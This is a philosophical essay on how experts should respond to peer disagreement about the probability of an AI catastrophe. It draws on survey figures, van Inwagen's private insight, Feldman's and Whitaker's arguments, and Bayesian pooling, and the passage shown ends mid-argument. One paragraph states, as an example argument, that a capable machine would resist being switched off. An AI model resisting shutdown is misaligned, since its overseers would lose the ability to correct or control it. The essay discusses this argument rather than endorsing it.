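# Private evidence, tacit expertise and unshareable reasons in the dispute over AI catastrophe

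## The dispute over AI catastrophe and the problem of disagreeing with equals

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about the chance that it will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some put it at one in five or higher this century. Others, with the same training and access to the same papers, put it near zero, and months of discussion barely change either side's estimate. Philosophers have written about how a reasonable person should respond when someone equally able reaches a different answer, but much of this work deals with people who share all their evidence. People in the AI dispute often say that they don't share all of theirs. They have built the systems, worked inside the companies or spent years with the arguments, and they believe they have seen something they cannot convey in a conversation. Whether such reasons justify holding firm affects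 how much weight governments and other outsiders should give each side.

### How far apart the experts are

The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a poll of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts about near-term events) conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability, in each of two scenarios, of a catastrophe directly due to AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave the following probabilities.

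| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Medians don't show how widely forecasts vary. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the total variation in this panel's forecasts, across all its questions, to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

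An older and larger survey gives a better idea of how much the answers vary. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean three times the median suggests many low answers and a minority of very high ones.

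Results also depend heavily on who answers and what they hear. People who came to the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* averaged 50.5% on an adapted version of the same question before the event began. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and its main question was an open one about what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few named an existential threat. That is weaker evidence against the worry than it looks, since a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a harm that seems certain. A modest probability also doesn't imply indifference. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described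 a survey in November in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Individual experts can disagree enormously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, while LeCun thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio at 20% and LeCun at under 0.01%, which would make LeCun's estimate at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's. That list takes its numbers second-hand, and neither Hinton nor LeCun treats such figures as measurements. LeCun calls any guess a wild one, and Hinton told CNN that people who offer these probabilities are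 "just giving you their gut feeling". Even so, it is hard to read the two as nearly agreeing.

The dispute could be about words, since definitions of AI catastrophe differ. The Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths, while Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each definition covers outcomes that the other excludes. An AI-designed pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity and then ended would count only under the institute's definition, and a world in which everyone survived under the permanent control of machines would count only under Grace and colleagues'. Some studies use a much lower threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years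 if business continues as usual.

People who give AI catastrophe a substantial probability this century are usually called the concerned, and those who give it a very small one are called the sceptics. Much of the disagreement disappears when the question covers less severe harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. But loose definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because it persists when everyone forecasts the same event. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

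### The restaurant bill

Should LeCun and Hinton each revise their opinion because the other disagrees? Philosophers usually start with simpler disagreements. In a case David Christensen introduced in 2007, some friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and decide to split the total evenly. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both saw the bill clearly, both are good at this kind of sum, and over the years each has been right about as often as the other. Neither has drunk more or slept less. How confident should the first diner now be that the share is $43?

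The two diners are epistemic peers, meaning that they are about equally well informed and about equally good at judging the question at hand. Conciliationism is the view that people who disagree with a peer must move their opinion towards the peer's. The steadfast view is that they may sometimes keep their opinion unchanged. Conciliationists differ over how far to move. In *Disagreement and Change of View*, Lougheed distinguishes a weak version, on which the diner must lower her confidence but may still believe her answer of $43, from a strong version, on which she must stop believing it until she has checked.

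Simple arithmetic shows why most people side with the conciliationists about the bill. Suppose each diner gets such sums right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance that both are wrong, with different answers, is at most 0.25%. Once they know that they disagree, these are the only possibilities left, so the first diner's chance of being right falls from 95% to about 49%. The disagreement has given her higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence, but no new evidence about the bill itself. If her friend got only 80% of such sums right, the same calculation would leave her at about 79%, and she could keep most of her confidence.

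So the diner has an incentive to judge her friend less reliable, and the easiest way is to reason that the answer is $43, her friend said $45, and so her friend made the mistake. Christensen's principle of Independence rules this out. In the 2011 wording that Lougheed quotes, one should assess the other person's credentials "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". The diner may cite her friend's third glass of wine or a string of past errors, but not her own sum, because that sum is in doubt.

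In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin retells an argument by Adam Elga that shows what goes wrong without such a restriction. Two copy-editors with equal records mark up the same series of articles, and nobody tells them the correct number of mistakes. If one of them were entitled to 70% confidence in her own count at every disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements she could expect to have been right in about seventy. She would have strong grounds for thinking herself the better editor, without any outside check. Elga calls that result absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

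Independence has its own trouble with extreme cases. In Justin's version of an objection from Thomas Kelly, an editor named Rory hears a respected colleague deny that the Black Death ever happened. Surely she may dismiss him because she has overwhelming evidence that it did, but that is the reasoning under dispute, which Independence requires her to set aside. Christensen replies that she has other grounds for dismissing him. A sane, informed person hardly ever makes an honest mistake of that size, so the colleague is probably joking, drunk or paying off a bet. Justin prefers to narrow the principle so that Rory need set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement really calls into question.

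According to the survey figures, somewhere between a third and a half of published AI researchers give a probability of 10% or more to outcomes as bad as extinction, and many others give far less. Jokes and drink will not explain a difference this widespread, so it is hard for either side to treat the other as Rory's colleague. Each is sometimes tempted to, because a sceptic may find 20% too absurd to be an honest estimate, and a concerned researcher may feel the same about 0.01%. Subtler explanations, such as money or the company people keep, remain possible and do not depend on the disputed reasoning, but both camps can use them.

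So conciliationism tells the two sides to move towards each other only if neither has an independent reason to think itself better placed. Anyone who wants to hold firm needs such a reason, and the obvious candidate is knowledge that the opponent lacks. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the number sounds scientific, "like he knows something we don't". She was criticising false precision, but the right question about Hubinger is whether he does know something we don't.

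### Four kinds of unshared reasons

People can fail to share a reason for very different causes, and the cause matters to what an opponent should make of it.

The least interesting case is a reason that nobody has shared yet. *Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In a comment published with the statement, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that AI agents can now discover and exploit real software vulnerabilities, and that her team sees this directly in its evaluation work. Someone who has not read her team's results knows less than Song does, and can fix that by reading them. Two people who keep talking should eventually run out of reasons like this to share, although there is so much writing on AI risk that it may take them a long time.

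Skill is harder to hand over. An engineer who has trained large models for years may look at the early readings from a training run and sense that it is about to fail, well before she can say what tipped her off. This is tacit knowledge, which shows itself in skilled performance and which its holder cannot fully put into words. In the dispute over catastrophe it appears as a feel for where the technology is going. Stephanie Chan, in another comment on the same statement, wrote that after a decade in AI the pace still surprises her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Her readers learn that she was surprised. They do not acquire whatever sense of the technology those years gave her. (A sceptic could fairly add that a run of surprises is an odd recommendation for anybody's feel for the future.)

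People can also differ in how an argument strikes them. One argument is that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off, and that a capable enough machine would therefore resist human control. Two people may both state this argument accurately and know the same objections and replies, yet it may seem nearly obvious to one and like a trick with the word "goal" to the other. Philosophers use the term "seeming" for the experience of a claim or an argument striking someone as correct. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen wondered whether he had an insight of this kind into free will that his colleague David Lewis lacked. Describing a seeming to someone does not give them the experience.

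Finally, people keep some reasons to themselves, out of duty or by choice. A lab employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers unreleased test results. A biologist who has found that a model can help to make a pathogen may withhold the details because they are an information hazard, true information that does harm when it spreads. People may also hold back to protect their reputations. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, insiders are more worried than their public statements suggest. Outsiders would still not know why, and an opponent needs those reasons to judge whether the fear is well founded.

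Private evidence, in the strict sense, is evidence that one person has and another still lacks after they have told each other everything they are able and allowed to share. A confidential result qualifies, but Song's test results do not, because she can publish them. The engineer's hunch may also qualify, though it is disputed whether a seeming is evidence at all.

### More evidence and better judgement

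Having more evidence is different from being better at judging the same evidence, and people who appeal to their expertise often confuse the two. If one diner noticed an extra dessert on the back of the bill, she has more evidence than her friend and can settle their disagreement by turning the bill over. If she is instead better at mental arithmetic, she has no extra evidence to show, and only a record of getting past sums right could persuade her friend.

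Philosophers' definitions of a peer treat this difference in two ways. As Justin explains, Elga counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally likely to be right about it, for whatever reason. Kelly compares them factor by factor, on access to evidence, intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. The choice of definition matters with AI because each side can have a different advantage. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, all the concerned participants were experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The experts probably know more about AI, and the superforecasters probably have better-tested judgement, at least about the near future. They are not peers on Kelly's definition, but they might be on Elga's if these advantages make them equally likely to be right.

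An engineer with a feel for training runs may notice signs that others miss, which gives her more evidence, or she may see what everyone sees and weigh it better. A confidential test result is clearly extra evidence, but its holder may still judge it badly.

Lougheed argues that philosophers have spent too long on idealised pairs of people with nearly equal evidence and ability, and that completely shared evidence is impossible in real life. Justin defends the idealised cases as a starting point for messier ones. Lougheed is surely right about the AI dispute, since no two participants have read, built and overheard the same things. But that does not mean they may ignore each other. LeCun has worked on neural networks for decades, as Hinton has, and presumably he too has hunches he cannot fully explain. If both men know this, they are again in symmetrical positions. Hinton would then need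 grounds for thinking that his unshared reasons are better than LeCun's, and under Independence he could not use LeCun's low estimate of the risk as those grounds.

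## Whether an insight one cannot communicate justifies holding firm

Van Inwagen and Lewis argued about free will in many conversations and a long correspondence. Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist, meaning he thinks that nobody could act freely if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. Lewis thought that people still could. By the end, van Inwagen had no doubt that Lewis understood all his arguments. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), van Inwagen asked how he could still be justified in disagreeing. His best guess was that he had some insight that, "for all his merits, is somehow denied to Lewis". The insight had to be incommunicable, because van Inwagen had said everything he knew how to say and Lewis had not changed his mind.

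Van Inwagen did not press the guess very hard. He was confident only that some good answer must exist, partly because he did not want to be left unable to accept any important philosophical claim. *Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the economist Robin Hanson thought van Inwagen was biased and that disagreeing with someone as clever as Lewis could not be reasonable. Reluctance to give up one's opinions is a poor reason for thinking that one has an insight, and van Inwagen later found better reasons.

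### Van Inwagen's examples and his case against himself

In a chapter of *Disagreement* (2010), edited by Richard Feldman and Ted Warfield, van Inwagen argued from everyday cases that people have some evidence they cannot communicate. He sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he cannot explain how he knows. Philosophers often cite chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females and supposedly cannot say what they go by. (Van Inwagen wasn't sure that such people exist, but hatcheries do employ them.) Mathematicians often feel certain of a statement before they can prove it. Since they often find a proof later, van Inwagen thought they probably had some sort of evidence all along.

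Van Inwagen believed incompatibilism and Lewis rejected it, but van Inwagen was unwilling to call either of them irrational. Suppose that a body of evidence can support at most one answer to a question, which Feldman calls the Uniqueness Thesis. Then if the two had exactly the same evidence, at least one of them was irrational. Van Inwagen needed incommunicable evidence to avoid this conclusion. If some accident of his brain had given him an extra piece of evidence, both of them would have judged their evidence correctly.

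Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, blocks this argument at an earlier step by rejecting the Uniqueness Thesis. If the same evidence can reasonably lead to either answer, both men can be rational without any hidden insight. But this would only excuse van Inwagen for being an incompatibilist, without giving him any reason to think incompatibilism is true. Someone deciding how seriously to take a danger needs to know which answer is more likely to be true.

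Van Inwagen then raised a dilemma against his own idea. He disagrees with many able philosophers about many things. If he explains each disagreement by a private insight, either the same accident of his brain produces all the insights or a different one produces each. A single accident that kept making him right would amount to what he called "my superior cognitive architecture", and he does not believe that his faculties are better than everyone else's. Many separate accidents all happening to him would be a remarkable coincidence. In the end he found the idea of private insight hard to believe, although he could neither give up his opinions nor answer the arguments against keeping them. Not everyone finds the coincidence troubling. Whitaker recalls hearing the philosopher Richard Swinburne remark, apparently in earnest, on how unlikely it was that he had started with all the correct beliefs.

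Whitaker thinks that the dilemma proves too little, because nobody has to claim a private insight in every dispute. People rarely talk a question through as thoroughly as van Inwagen and Lewis did, and most disagreements probably persist because someone has left out something they could have said. So a person might rely on private insight only once or twice in a lifetime, and a single lucky accident is believable.

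That answers the charge of coincidence, but it raises the problem of knowing which disagreement is the one where the insight is real. In 1996 van Inwagen claimed insight on three philosophical questions on which Lewis opposed him, and he made the same guess about his political beliefs. His convictions presumably all felt much alike to him, so he would need some sign other than conviction to tell which one rests on a real insight.

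### Why one's own insight might count for more

One answer is that if a claim keeps seeming true to someone, that is already a reason for them to believe it. In a passage that Richard Feldman quotes in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), the philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines learning about people whose moral outlook prizes cruelty. Even after considering whether someone could rationally hold that outlook, he still finds cruelty obviously wrong. Rosen says that he therefore still has a reason to condemn it, "the reason provided by the seeming". He grants that people who lack this impression may be fully justified in disagreeing with him.

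Cruelty is an easy case for Rosen's idea, though. Nearly everyone shares Rosen's impression, and Feldman suggests that a long talk with someone who admires cruelty would reveal enough other odd views to cast doubt on their whole outlook. That would give us a reason to distrust their judgement beyond the impression itself. A proper test of Rosen's idea would be a dispute in which the other side seems sensible about everything else.

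In his chapter on moral intuitions in Feldman and Warfield's volume, Ralph Wedgwood tries to explain why one's own impressions should have a special status. When eating meat strikes a woman as wrong, the impression can lead her directly to believe that it is wrong. Her brother's impression that it is fine cannot guide her directly, because she has to learn that he has it, form an opinion about how reliable his impressions are and reason from there. Wedgwood concludes that she can have a "fundamental trust" in her own intuitions that she could not possibly have in her brother's. Each may therefore rationally be more confident in their own view.

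Wedgwood is surely right that she is aware of her own feelings directly and learns of her brother's only through what he tells her. It is less clear why this should make her own feelings more trustworthy. Her brother might lie or express himself badly, which is a reason to discount his report a little. But once she is sure what he feels, she still has to decide whose feelings are the better guide, and the fact that one set is hers does not help her decide. Wedgwood himself says that a person's upbringing, culture or character may produce moral intuitions that are false but fit together so perfectly that no further reflection exposes the error. He calls any such cause a moral evil demon, and he thinks there is a good chance that some are really at work.

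In another chapter of the same book, Earl Conee offers a more modest defence. He imagines two students, Smith and Jones, considering the claim that any things together make up a further thing, so that a teacup and the Moon are parts of some third object. Smith has an intuition that this is true, Jones has no such intuition, and each knows this about the other. Their professor, whom they have every reason to trust, tells them that an intuition supports a claim only for the person who has it. Conee argues that even if the professor is wrong, the students are reasonable to believe him. Smith then has better support for the claim than Jones does, and they may rationally differ about it even though they have told each other everything.

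Conee does not say that intuitions are private in this way. He finds it "quite mysterious" why having an intuition should always count for more than knowing, even with certainty, that someone else has it. His argument protects people who have good reason to believe in private support, but it gives little protection to anyone who has read the objections. Smith's position is also easier than van Inwagen's was, because Jones has no intuition about the teacup and the Moon, whereas Lewis held the opposite view and may well have had an intuition behind it.

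Later defenders have put more weight on the quality of the insight. Michael Bergmann argued that two people who recognise each other as equally good thinkers can both rationally go on disagreeing after full disclosure. John Pittard asked in his 2013 dissertation whether "partisan, dispute-dependent reasons" can ever justify doubting an opponent's reliability. He later argued that they can when a person has real insight into why the disputed claim is true. On this view, someone who sees that an argument works is better placed than someone who only thinks so, even if the two experiences feel exactly the same.

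This view is partly right, since a student who follows a proof has a better reason to believe the theorem than one who misreads it and feels just as sure. But it is useless as advice in a live dispute. It allows van Inwagen to hold firm if he really sees the truth about free will, but he can check whether he does only by consulting the same conviction. It also doesn't help an outsider who has to choose between the two men.

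### The dean on the quad

Feldman's case against private insight grew out of a course he taught to religious believers and atheists. Most of the students kept their beliefs and regarded one another as reasonable. Feldman wanted to know whether equally able people could still disagree and rightly regard each other as reasonable after sharing their reasons. He considered the suggestion that each side had further evidence it could not express, such as a strong sense that the arguments on balance favoured its view.

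Feldman compared an insight one cannot communicate with ordinary eyesight. Two honest people with equally good vision, who know this about each other, look out of a window onto a college quad. One seems to see the dean standing there and the other sees nobody. Until they speak, it is reasonable for each to trust their own eyes. Once they have spoken, both know that something has gone wrong with one of them, but neither knows which. Feldman thinks that both should then suspend judgement. The first person cannot share his visual experience, but that gives him no reason to think that the other person is the one with the problem.

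In his other example, two detectives investigate a crime that only one person can have committed. One has strong evidence against a suspect called Lefty, and the other has equally strong evidence against a suspect called Righty. Each reasonably believes their own suspect is guilty until they learn about each other's evidence. If the first detective still believed Lefty was guilty after that, Feldman says, she would be favouring her evidence merely because she had found it.

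Both cases rest on the principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence". An atheist cannot feel a believer's sense of God's presence, but learning that she has it gives him some evidence he lacked before. Whitaker sets out the argument in four steps, roughly as follows.

1. Each side can learn that the other has private evidence.
2. Knowing that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim.
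3. If the other person is a peer, one should treat their private evidence as equal to one's own unless one has some further reason to prefer one's own.
4. Without such a reason, both sides should suspend judgement.

Conee shows why step 2 needs care with an example in which a prankster puts Jones's coffee mug in the conference room to make Smith think Jones has been there. Anyone who knows about the prank knows that Smith has evidence of Jones's visit, but this gives them no reason to believe that Jones was there. Conee does not think this quite refutes the principle, because the look of the room may still be slight evidence of a visit, which the news of the prank cancels completely. So evidence that someone else has evidence usually counts for something, but it can stop counting when one learns how that person got their evidence.

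Whitaker describes a simpler example that David Christensen uses to reach Feldman's conclusion. Two friends look at their watches and find that the times differ by about ten minutes. The watches are of similar quality and, as far as either friend knows, equally reliable. It would be silly for one of them to trust his own watch because it is on his wrist. Whitaker objects that people can set two watches side by side, whereas nobody can step outside their own point of view to compare it with someone else's. But this only makes the comparison harder, and someone who could not check either watch against a clock would not gain a reason to prefer his own.

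Lougheed objects that both sides can use these defences of private evidence, just as Hinton and LeCun can both appeal to their hunches. Wedgwood, for example, allows both the vegetarian and her brother to trust their own intuitions. One side may well have an insight, but if both can claim one with equal sincerity, their claims don't help us tell which side has it.

### Whether the other side's evidence is as good

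Whitaker attacks step 3. In his view, Feldman treats knowing *about* someone's evidence as if it were knowing the evidence itself. The detective who suspects Lefty has not read her colleague's file on Righty. Feldman stipulates that the two files are equally good, but if the colleague's evidence is private, she could never find that out. She can tell only that it was enough to convince him. She has no reason to think it either weaker than her own or as strong. Whitaker infers that her own evidence, which she has in front of her, keeps its natural advantage.

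He is right about how little she knows. But her ignorance does not support her view, because her colleague has not read her file either and can argue in the same way that Righty did it. If their chief had read neither file and knew only that two equally good detectives had become convinced of opposite things, he would have no reason to bet on either suspect. The detective knows more than the chief because she has read one of the files, and how confident she should be depends on what was in it. If it holds clear film of Lefty committing the crime, her evidence is much stronger than a detective normally needs to become convinced, so she should expect her colleague's file to be weaker and can stay fairly confident. If it holds two shaky witnesses and a motive, she should expect his file to contain something similar, and she loses most of her advantage over the chief.

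So Whitaker's point helps people whose private evidence is unusually strong and who can tell that it is. That could be true of someone with a document or a test result, because people know from other cases how far to trust such evidence. A bare insight is much harder to grade, because its owner can judge its strength only by how certain she feels, and people often feel certain when they are wrong.

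In another of Christensen's cases, two equally good meteorologists study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 55% while the other puts it at 45%. Whitaker extends the case by having the first forecaster recheck the data more carefully, after which 55% looks even more obviously right to her. He accepts that this added obviousness is not independent evidence, because it comes from the reasoning that her colleague disputes. Her second look might still be worth something if her colleague had not taken one, but if he did, and 45% now looks obvious to him, they are in the same position as before.

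Whitaker does not think that private evidence always justifies holding firm. He holds that people may usually keep their opinions because most disagreements go little further than people discovering that they disagree. He treats a long disagreement with a recognised peer as the hard case, because both people may realise that everything would seem the same to them if they were the one who was wrong. The dispute over AI catastrophe is such a disagreement, at least among those who have spent months talking to each other, so it falls where Whitaker's defence of private evidence is weakest.

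### Explaining the opponent away

Someone who feels sure of an insight can also try to explain why the other person has missed it. Feldman imagines believers who think that atheists suffer from a kind of blindness about religion, and atheists who think that believers are satisfying a psychological need. If either explanation were correct, it would account for the opponent's impression without supposing that the impression is true, as the prank does in Conee's example.

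Feldman replies that such a diagnosis needs evidence like any other claim. If there is good evidence of who is blind, the two sides can discuss it, and both should end up trusting the better judge. Without that evidence, the diagnosis gives neither side a reason to hold firm. Feldman applies this to his own atheism, which would be easier to defend if he could show that religious belief arises from a psychological need. He is inclined to think it does, but admits he can't say so with any confidence.

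The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks that dismissing opponents as biased succeeds less often than people suppose. Besides showing that an opponent is biased, one needs grounds for thinking oneself less biased, and people are bad at judging that. In studies that Emily Pronin and her colleagues published in 2002, people rated themselves as less prone to a range of common biases than the average American, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Looking inward does not help much, because people generally don't notice their own biases at work, so finding no prejudice in oneself is only weak evidence of being unprejudiced.

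Each camp in the AI dispute can attribute the other's view to money or social ties. Both explanations could be true, in which case neither side would gain an advantage. Such an explanation is more convincing when opponents can check the evidence for it, such as a record of who funded the work or of how someone's forecasts changed after they took a new job. Even then, it only weakens the opponent's testimony and doesn't show that one's own insight is real.

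### A reason from outside the dispute

The insights in van Inwagen's everyday examples are eventually checked, unlike his insight about free will. His wife tells him that she was angry, the chicks grow up into hens and cockerels, and the mathematician finds a proof or a counterexample. After enough of these checks, a person who cannot explain how he knows can still point to how often he has been right, and even his opponents can verify that record.

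One of van Inwagen's mathematical cases is the logician Kurt Gödel, who was convinced that the number of points on a line is the third smallest infinite size. The standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute this. Gödel's conviction deserves some respect because of his record on other questions, but the conviction itself has never been tested. Van Inwagen's sense that free will and determinism conflict is in the same position, or a worse one, because philosophers have few settled results on which to build a record.

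This is why van Inwagen's guess fails Christensen's test of Independence. Van Inwagen claims no reason, apart from the disagreement itself, for thinking his opponents lack an insight he has, so Christensen thinks he should move towards their view. Wedgwood traces the demand for such a reason to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

Whitaker thinks the demand has absurd results. Van Inwagen would have to ignore his sense that his wife is angry as soon as her sister said she wasn't. A savant who simply sees the answers to sums, and has never been wrong, would have to ignore what she sees when another savant gets a different answer. But van Inwagen's past success in reading his wife's moods is itself an independent reason to trust his sense, as long as he has been right more often than the sister, so he can meet the demand and still trust himself. The savants are a harder case. Whitaker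 says each may stick to an answer she sees vividly enough, while Christensen says both should become less confident. If their records are equally good, Christensen has the stronger argument, because both answers are vivid and at least one is wrong.

The demand for independent support would require some people to give up a great deal. Whitaker mentions a believer with powerful mystical experiences, who has no record to show an atheist and would have to set the experiences aside. Wedgwood points out that any argument for the reliability of a person's moral intuitions would have to rely on those same intuitions. If everyone needed independent support for them, hardly any disputed moral belief would survive. This is a serious objection to applying the demand everywhere, but it has less force for predictions, because events eventually show whether they were right. A person's reasons for expecting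 an AI catastrophe may include some moral judgements, but the claim that machines will escape human control is a prediction.

Whitaker also complains that independent evidence can be too hard to collect. Sometimes it is, but people can act without it. Feldman describes two travellers who come to a fork that is not on their map. They take different roads, and both act sensibly, although neither has any reason to believe that their road is the correct one. In the same way, people may take precautions against a danger, or decline to, without being entitled to feel sure about it.

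An unshareable insight can justify holding firm when the person who has it has a reason from outside the dispute to think it better than the opponent's. For a researcher who senses that AI will end in catastrophe, or that it won't, the closest equivalent to van Inwagen's knowledge of his wife would be a record of earlier hunches about AI, written down in advance, that proved more accurate than those of the people who now disagree. Nobody can have such a record on human extinction, so the researcher would have to argue from success on nearer questions, and a sceptic could fairly ask why that success should carry over.

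## How much unshared evidence can move a probability

If the concerned and the sceptics disagree because each side has seen evidence that the other hasn't, we can use probability theory to work out how strong that evidence must be and how far each side should move its estimate on hearing the other's opinion.

The sums are easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change them:

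new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of three triples the odds that the claim is true.

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group gave a probability of 20% and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. These are odds of 0.25 and 0.0012, a ratio of about 208. If both groups began with a common prior (the same probability before anyone received separate information), their evidence must differ in strength by that factor. A positive result from a medical test that detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it would multiply the odds by 208 only if the test gave a false alarm in about one healthy person in 230.

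Neither side's evidence has to account for the whole factor. If both sides started at 1%, the concerned would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 in favour of catastrophe, and the sceptics would need evidence with a ratio of about 8.4 against it. Different starting points could explain part of the gap. If the concerned began at 5% and the sceptics at 0.5%, that would account for a factor of about 10, leaving a factor of about 20 for their evidence to explain.

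### Pooling the two opinions

Someone who trusts both groups would like to end up where she would be if she had all their evidence. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, derives a formula for doing this when she shares their prior and their evidence is independent. In odds, it is:

pooled odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ prior odds

Each person's odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that person's evidence. Multiplying two people's odds therefore counts the prior twice, and dividing by the prior odds removes one copy. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) gives the same correction. "Independent" means that someone who already knew whether the catastrophe would happen would learn nothing about what one side had seen from learning what the other had seen.

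The table applies the formula to 20% and 0.12%.

| Common prior | Ratio of the concerned group's evidence | Ratio of the sceptics' evidence | Pooled probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 500 for | 2.4 for | 38% |
| 1% | 25 for | 8.4 against | 2.9% |
| 5% | 4.8 for | 44 against | 0.6% |
| 30% | 1.7 against | 357 against | 0.07% |

A higher prior produces a lower answer because the two opinions stay fixed at 20% and 0.12%. With a higher prior, the sceptics needed stronger evidence to get down to 0.12%, and the concerned needed less to get to 20%.

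None of these answers is close to the average of the two opinions, which is about 10%. Many people see averaging as the natural way to give a peer equal weight. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects this view, which he illustrates with an agnostic at 50% and an atheist at 10% who would both move to 30%. Pettigrew and Weisberg use a coin of unknown bias to show how averaging goes wrong. One person flips it 20 times and gets 5 heads, and a friend flips it 20 times and gets 15. Together they have 20 heads in 40 flips, so the coin is probably close to fair. Averaging their opinions instead concentrates probability around 25% and 75% heads, with less between them, where the coin's true bias most likely lies.

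Pooling can even give an answer outside the range of the two opinions, as it does in the first and last rows. In Weatherson's example, an urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, and someone secretly marks one. An expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others drawn at random. She counts seven white marbles, so she is 70% confident that the marked one is white. A second expert sees the marked marble with nine others from a fresh draw, and also counts seven white. Someone who hears both reports should be 84% confident, because each expert has separate evidence for white. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. They also point out that a rule like this still treats people equally, since the answer doesn't depend on who holds which opinion. A conciliationist can therefore use such a rule instead of averaging.

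If the second expert had looked into the same jar, the listener should have stayed at 70%. The formula fails when evidence overlaps because it counts the shared part twice. Suppose the concerned and the sceptics both began at 1%, and both had read published test results that quadruple the odds of catastrophe. Pooling should then start from the probability they would hold after reading only those results, which is just under 4%. This lowers the pooled probability from 2.9% to 0.7%.

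Making this correction requires knowing what the two sides share. Weatherson notes that experts usually have some training in common that outsiders lack, and that outsiders can't easily tell which part of an opinion comes from it. Sometimes one expert may know everything that the other knows and more. If the listener can't tell which expert that is, he finds that she should roughly follow whoever has moved furthest from the prior, since a strong opinion suggests strong evidence. With a prior of 1% that would favour the concerned, and with 5% it would favour the sceptics, if one measures the movement in odds. (The advice assumes that both experts reason well. Cranks have strong opinions too.)

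A harder problem is that the formula is for a listener who knows both experts' opinions when neither expert knows the other's, whereas the two sides in the AI dispute have already heard each other. Weatherson calls how to treat experts who know each other's opinions and still disagree one of the biggest open questions in the area. The figures of 2.9% and 0.6% are therefore more useful as illustrations of how pooling works than as estimates of the danger.

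### Having evidence and hearing about it

Pooling also takes each opinion at face value. A listener who heard only from the concerned would adopt their 20%, which makes sense only if she thinks their evidence is as strong as they believe.

Suppose an engineer initially put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%. She has since spent years inside an AI lab, and what she has seen there seems to her 25 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, so she is now at 20%. She can't share any of this evidence, so her listener learns only that she is convinced. As Easwaran and colleagues explain, the listener then needs the likelihood ratio for the report, which is how much more often someone like this engineer would report such an opinion if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

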